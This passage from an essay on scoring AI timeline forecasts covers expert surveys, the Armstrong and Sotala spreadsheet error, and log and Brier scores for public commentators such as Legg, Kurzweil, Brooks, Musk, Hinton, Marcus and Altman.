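Each median in the 2016 task forecasts is based on only about 22 answers, because each of the 352 respondents saw four of the 32 tasks and one version of the question. In 2023 each task had around 250 answers. The three medians for a task may also come from three different people, so the resulting curve may not match any one respondent's. AI Impacts found in 2016 that researchers' predictions varied a lot, although more than half of the respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about HLMI.

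Another source of error is that the experts estimated whether a task would be feasible, but Levermore could only check whether someone had done it. He acknowledges that this probably makes his count too low. For example, the experts gave Angry Birds an 85 percent chance by 2022. That estimate may have been right about what a laboratory could have done, but a leading laboratory has little reason to spend a year on winning the game's AI competition. The effect is likely to be strongest for games, which laboratories dropped as they turned to language models, so it may also explain part of the experts' apparent error in ordering.

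The milestones are also far from independent. Progress in language models probably explains most of the five successes among the tasks involving answers, essays and code, and the Putnam, theorem and Millennium forecasts all failed within the same two or three years. Levermore warns that accuracy on these tasks may not carry over to longer forecasts. The HLMI curves have hardly been tested directly. If HLMI still isn't feasible, the 2016 curve from people who answered in years has a penalty of 0.07 and the curve from those who answered in probabilities has a penalty of 0.01, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.06 to 1 after ten years.

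## Rescoring public commentators

Survey respondents are anonymous and each give three points on a curve, while public commentators speak under their own names and usually give a single date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to judge 95 such dates together in *How We're Predicting AI*, but one of their main conclusions rested on a spreadsheet error.

### Ninety-five dates

Two researchers had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year. If the speaker gave a range, he took the midpoint. If the speaker gave a 50 percent chance of AI by a certain year, or only named a year by which AI would exist, he took that year. The results are easy to plot but hard to score, because a year the speaker thought AI had a 50 percent chance of meeting is recorded the same way as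 one the speaker thought it had a 95 percent chance of meeting.

The predicted dates were widely scattered, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the speaker's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 put AI within five years of the speaker's expected death.

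They then compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. Because 34 percent of the expert predictions and 39 percent of the non-expert predictions lay 16 to 25 years ahead, they concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the claim in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and reported standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

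But the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, worked out that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each speaker arrived at a predicted date. "Expert authority" in that column seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's reliance on experts, so an expert who gave reasons was counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the speaker's field.

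| Speaker | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

After the correction, the predicted dates are still scattered, and the evidence against the Maes-Garreau law still holds. The cluster also remains, except among the "others". The claim about experts no longer holds. The new table shows that experts give different dates, but not that they forecast better. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it.

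Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions whose dates had passed had looked about as far ahead as the rest. This is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it seems. All 15 failed because human-level AI didn't exist by 2012, and a judge can't count that one fact as 15 separate failures. A prediction for 2040, however foolish, couldn't have been among the failures because its date hadn't passed.

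### Lists of missed deadlines

The same problem affects websites that collect failed predictions. Boys Who Cried AI's *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* has 34 entries, from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years to several from 2026. Twenty are closed, all marked incorrect, and 14 are open. The site has no category for predictions that came true, and none of its entries is a prediction that AI *won't* do something by a certain date.

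On such a list, the predictions with the earliest deadlines are the first to be marked wrong, even when one person made several. In 2017 Masayoshi Son predicted that the singularity would arrive within 30 years and that computers would beat people on IQ tests within one year. The site closed his entry as incorrect because of the one-year prediction, and nobody can grade the 30-year prediction before 2047.

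"Not for fifty years" has the opposite pattern. An early arrival would refute it at once, but it can't appear on a list of missed deadlines for half a century. A commenter on Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* recalls that in 2014 AI experts thought a program that could win at Go was at least ten years away. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. A list of only missed deadlines omits such failures, so it makes optimists look worse than they were. Scoring only events that have happened creates the reverse bias.

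Including successes helps, but the timing of resolutions still distorts the result. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled 5 of its 11 forecasts and counted one as a hit, a rate of 20 percent. It rated three of the remaining six "on track". If those three come true before anything else resolves, the rate will rise to 50 percent.

Annual gradings are better when they include sceptics. Of the eleven predictions about 2025 that jessicata evaluated, the only one she marked simply as correct came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that he and Miles Brundage had listed. She marked one of her own predictions false because she had underestimated language models. Her collection of predictions made in 2025 extends to 2035, so in the first few years she can mostly grade only the short-term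 ones.

The State of AI Report (2026) avoids this problem by giving each prediction about a year to come true. Nathan Benaich and his co-authors grade them all in the next edition and never edit the wording. Of 69 predictions, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. They describe the misses as mostly "timing, more than direction", but still count them as misses. For example, they predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war. They graded this a miss in 2019, and the grade still stands, even though chips were central to export controls by 2022.

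The predictions have no probabilities, so the hit rate of 48 percent is hard to interpret. If a partly right prediction counts as a miss and each prediction is treated as 80 percent likely, the average Brier score is 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time. But a rival who had given each prediction a 10 percent chance would have scored 0.39. The authors say most of these events were unlikely. If informed people really had thought so, getting almost half right would be impressive.

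Brundage did give probabilities. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he reports a Brier score of 0.22 and calls it "slightly better than chance but not great". That judgment was too harsh, given the probabilities he assigned. Eleven of his forecasts had resolved, with probabilities from 60 to 95 percent. These implied that 7.75 would come true, and seven did. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same probabilities would have expected a score of 0.19.

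### Three imaginary commentators

Suppose three commentators talk about AGI every January for eleven years. The first always says "next year" and means a 50 percent chance within twelve months. The second is a moderate who always says 10 percent, and the third is a sceptic who always says 1 percent. AGI arrives in year 11. The table gives their log scores, with each forecast scored only on the year it covers.

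| Commentator | After ten quiet years | After AGI arrives in year 11 | On a list of missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Next year" (50%) | 6.9 | 7.6 | Ten misses |
| Moderate (10%) | 1.1 | 3.4 | Nothing |
| Sceptic (1%) | 0.1 | 4.7 | Nothing |

The sceptic has the best score for ten years, until the event occurs and adds 4.6 to the sceptic's penalty. The moderate, who would not have appeared on a list of missed deadlines, then finishes first. The "next year" commentator finishes last, despite being right in the end, because each of the ten wrong years added 0.69 to that commentator's penalty.

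The commentators' ranking depends on when AGI arrives. The "next year" commentator would have won if AGI had arrived in the first three years, and would have beaten the sceptic if it had arrived in the first six. The moderate wins if it arrives between year 4 and year 25, and the sceptic wins if it arrives later. Under the Brier score, the totals for an arrival in year 11 are 2.75 for the "next year" commentator, 0.91 for the moderate and 0.98 for the sceptic. The sceptic does almost as well as the moderate because no single year can add more than 1 to a total.

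### Legg's curve

Scoring real commentators requires a rule for turning their words into probabilities. Here, "probably" and "I think" mean 60 to 80 percent, a flat "will" or "won't" means 80 to 95 percent, and "for sure" or "completely obvious" means 95 to 99 percent. The evaluation date is the end of 2026. Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman believe AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the AGI forecasts are also scored as if Huang and Brockman are right.

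Shane Legg's 2011 forecast needs the least conversion, since he gave dates for 10, 50 and 90 percent (2018, 2028 and 2050). The straight-line method gives a hazard of 1.5 percent a year up to 2018 and 5.9 percent a year from then until 2028. His penalty is 0.58 if 2026 ends without AGI and 3.4 if AGI arrived in September. Legg also described his forecast as a log-normal curve with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. That curve is narrower than his percentages imply and gives penalties of 0.57 and 2.6 for the same two cases, so his score depends more on what counts as AGI than on the choice of curve.

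Two years earlier, Legg had been more certain of the date. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reports second-hand that he expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval from 2018 to 2036. With a median at the end of 2026, that forecast has a penalty of 0.69 if 2026 ends without AGI, not much worse than the 2011 forecast's. But if AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, the 2009 forecast will have a penalty of 3.0 and the 2011 forecast only 1.3, because the 2011 range extends to 2050.

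In 2025 Legg remarked that his forecast "now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years!" That is true only if his curve has changed since 2011. On the straight-line curve, fourteen years without AGI should have lowered the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 16 percent, so by keeping the 50 percent he in effect raised his hazard from about 6 to 23 percent a year. Even on the log-normal curve, the chance would have fallen to about 33 percent. The progress of AI since 2011 could easily justify the change, but a judge should score the result as a new, bolder forecast.

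### Kurzweil against Brooks

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has long predicted AGI by 2029. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, one of his best-known critics, as calling that date "Nonsense". For the book *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford asked both men and other experts for the date by which there would be at least a 50 percent chance of AGI. According to the extract on the website of the publisher Packt, 18 people answered. Kurzweil's 2029 was the earliest date and Brooks's 2200 the latest.

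Ford's wording makes both dates medians, so the conversion is simple. Counted from the end of 2018, they imply constant hazards of 6.3 percent a year for Kurzweil and 0.38 percent for Brooks. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, Kurzweil's penalty will be 0.50 and Brooks's 0.03, which favors Brooks by 1.6 to 1. If it arrived that September, the penalties would be 3.2 and 5.6, which favors Kurzweil by more than 10 to 1. With these hazards, Kurzweil scores better than Brooks if AGI arrives any time before about 2066, which is 37 years after his median date.

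A constant hazard may be unfair to Brooks, who thinks AGI needs a long series of advances. If both hazards rise linearly from zero instead, his penalty for the eight years without AGI falls to almost nothing, but his penalty if AGI arrives in September rises to 8.0.

Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that he wished he had said 2300. That change has lowered his penalty by only 0.01 since 2019, and would raise it by 0.43 if AGI arrived in September. He argued that AGI can't come before cars that drive themselves anywhere, since any AGI could drive. He cited Chris Urmson, a former head of Google's self-driving project, who expected the introduction of such cars to take 30 to 50 years. If so, the chance of AGI by any date can't exceed the chance of such cars by then. The argument is reasonable, but it won't persuade someone who expects AGI in 2030, because they would expect AGI to solve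 driving too.

Kurzweil's older prediction concerns a different event. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges talking to it couldn't tell it from a person. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (KurzweilAI, 2002) gives the rules. The claim is a flat "will", so it should get one score when the bet ends, 0.05 to 0.22 if a computer passes and 1.6 to 3.0 if none does. Forecasters answering a Metaculus question about the same bet, *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test* (Barnett, 2020), have put the chance of a pass at 85 percent. A win for Kurzweil would therefore be better evidence of his foresight in 2002 than of his judgment now.

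### "No earlier than"

Most of Brooks's other predictions are easier to test. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables of them, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He has graded them every year since. He labels each one "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

Brooks concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that he did well but was "a little too optimistic". But "no earlier than" is a safe form of prediction because it stays correct if the event comes much later or never. Brooks acknowledges this in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He now considers his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet expects to mark them as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. A judge scoring the whole curve would penalize a hazard that jumped in 2036 if nothing happened for the next thirty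 years. But Brooks never said how fast the chance would rise after his dates, so the judge can score him only up to them.

One of Brooks's open predictions is that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Treated as a flat "won't", this gives a hazard of 0.2 to 0.7 percent a year. His penalty for nine years without such a robot is between 0.02 and 0.07, and his penalty if one arrived in mid-2027 would be between 5.0 and 6.4.

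Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for cases in which something seems to have happened but not in the way people promised. For example, Waymo's taxis drive without anyone at the wheel, but remote staff sometimes tell them what to do. The distinction is real, but a forecaster who draws it after the fact can use it to avoid being scored as wrong. For his prediction about driverless taxis in fifty US cities, Brooks instead relaxed his definition so that Waymo's cars would count against him. He still expects to be right, because Waymo was aiming for only ten cities in 2026.

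### Musk's moving deadlines

In 2020 Elon Musk thought AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. He later gave deadlines of the end of 2025 ("probably") and then the end of 2026 ("for sure"). The three remarks concern roughly the same event, so it is fairest to score them as successive versions of one forecast. The dates below assume he made each remark in the middle of the year.

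| Remark | Conversion | In force | Penalty without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60–80% within five years | Mid-2020 to mid-2024 | 0.7–1.3 |
| 2024 | 60–80% by the end of 2025 | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 0.6–1.1 |
| 2025 | 95–99% by the end of 2026 | Mid-2025 to the end of 2026 | 3.0–4.6 |
| Total | | | 4.3–7.0 |

Someone who had given superintelligence a 10 percent chance a year over the same period would have a penalty of about 0.7. Scoring Musk's three remarks separately and adding the results would give 4.8 to 7.8, but that total would count some months twice.

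About two thirds of the total comes from "for sure". If he had said "probably" again in 2025, the total would be 2.3 to 4.0. Even if superintelligence had come in September, his penalty would be 3.0 to 4.9, because the years in which he had expected it too soon would still count against him.

Another deadline that Musk has moved is easier to defend. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029, and in 2026 he gave 2031 for much the same thing. If both dates were medians, they fit a constant hazard of 14 percent a year, and his penalty for the two years between would be only 0.28.

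The next table compares Musk with the three AGI forecasters. For those three, it includes only penalties since the end of 2018, when Ford's survey appeared, and the ranges come from using different curves. Musk's penalties start in mid-2020, and his row treats superintelligence as the event.

| Forecaster | If 2026 ends without the event | If it happened in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg (2011 forecast) | 0.47–0.56 | 2.6–3.3 |
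| Kurzweil | 0.37–0.50 | 2.8–3.2 |
| Brooks | 0.00–0.03 | 5.6–8.0 |
| Musk | 4.3–7.0 | 3.0–4.9 |

Kurzweil has a reputation for extreme optimism, but his record since 2018 is almost the same as Legg's.

### Hinton's radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. If we read "completely obvious" as a probability of 95% to 99%, and deep learning was not doing better than radiologists by the end of 2021, the forecast gets a log score of 3.0 to 4.6 and a Brier score of 0.90 to 0.98.

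But Hinton's remark combines a forecast with advice, and the usual evidence against it concerns the advice. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That increase shows it would have been a mistake to stop training radiologists, but not whether software could read scans better than they could, since hospitals might have kept hiring for legal reasons or because demand for scans was growing. Hinton was clearly wrong if he meant the whole job of a radiologist. If he meant reading one common type of scan, a judge would need to compare software and doctors directly, and a result in his favor would lower his penalty to between 0.01 and 0.05.

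Both websites also end the quotation before Hinton says, in the recording of his talk, that it might take ten years. If we take that to mean 70 percent within five years and 95 percent within ten, his penalty at the end of 2021 falls to 1.2. If deep learning still can't do the job better by the end of 2026, the penalty rises to 3.0, so the forecast scores badly even with the extra time.

### Which statements to count

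A judge can change any of these results by choosing different statements. Brooks also lists Musk's predictions about Tesla's cars. In 2015 Musk expected "complete autonomy" by 2017, and in 2016, 2017 and 2019 he gave new dates, none more than about two years away. If each remark meant an 80 percent chance within two years, he was assuming a hazard of 0.8 a year, and his penalty for the five years to 2020 is 4.0. That is good evidence that his dates tend to be early, but adding this penalty to his score for superintelligence would mix two different events.

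Forecasters also choose which statements to make. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. If "high confidence" meant 90 percent, his Brier score is 0.06, which is excellent. But he wrote and graded the predictions himself, and several said only that something wouldn't happen within a year. His forecast that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027 is a harder test. Reading "won't" as a probability of 80 to 95 percent, he will get a log score of 0.05 to 0.22 if he is right and 1.6 to 3.0 if he is wrong. If Huang's view of GPT-6 Astra is correct, the forecast is already wrong.

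People can grade their own predictions inaccurately even when the predictions were good. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh asked volunteers to assess the predictions in one of Kurzweil's books. The volunteers found them surprisingly accurate, but Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate. Brundage asked two specialists to help him judge the hardest cases among his own forecasts. On one specialist's advice, he counted his forecast of "impressive" progress in one field as false.

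The judge should choose the event and the sources, such as every interview in which the speaker gave a date for AGI, before looking at the results. Repeating a claim shouldn't multiply the penalty. Kurzweil has named 2029 for decades, and itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reports that he still stood by it in September 2026. If he is wrong, that should count as one miss. But each repetition starts a new version of the forecast. If 2029 was still his median in September, his implied annual hazard had risen from 6 to 21 percent since Ford's survey, so the next three years without AGI would add more to his penalty than the last eight did.

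### Commentators who give no number

*Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Altman, the head of OpenAI, described humanity as "on the eve of the singularity". The singularity has no agreed threshold, and Altman gave no date. A year earlier he had said that "the takeoff has started", so it isn't clear whether he thinks the singularity is getting closer. Demis Hassabis used a similar image in 2026, "the foothills of the singularity", but he equated the singularity with AGI and added "maybe around 2030, plus or minus a year", which is specific enough for a judge to draw a curve.

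For Altman, the judge could allow any curve with a median of up to two years. His Brier score could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.00 if nothing that counts as a singularity has happened by the end of 2028. It is better to look for a dated remark by him. In 2025 he said that AGI would "probably" arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029. Reading "probably" as 60% to 80% gives him a Brier score of 0.04 to 0.16 if AGI arrives by then and 0.36 to 0.64 if it doesn't.

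Altman also said his confidence in pushing "the button on full RSI" with nothing going wrong for people was "not super-high". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps making itself more capable without human help. "Not super-high" could mean 20 percent or 80 percent. The claim also applies only if someone pushes the button, and Altman called in the same interview for limits on how far such self-improvement may go. If governments impose those limits, the claim can't be scored.
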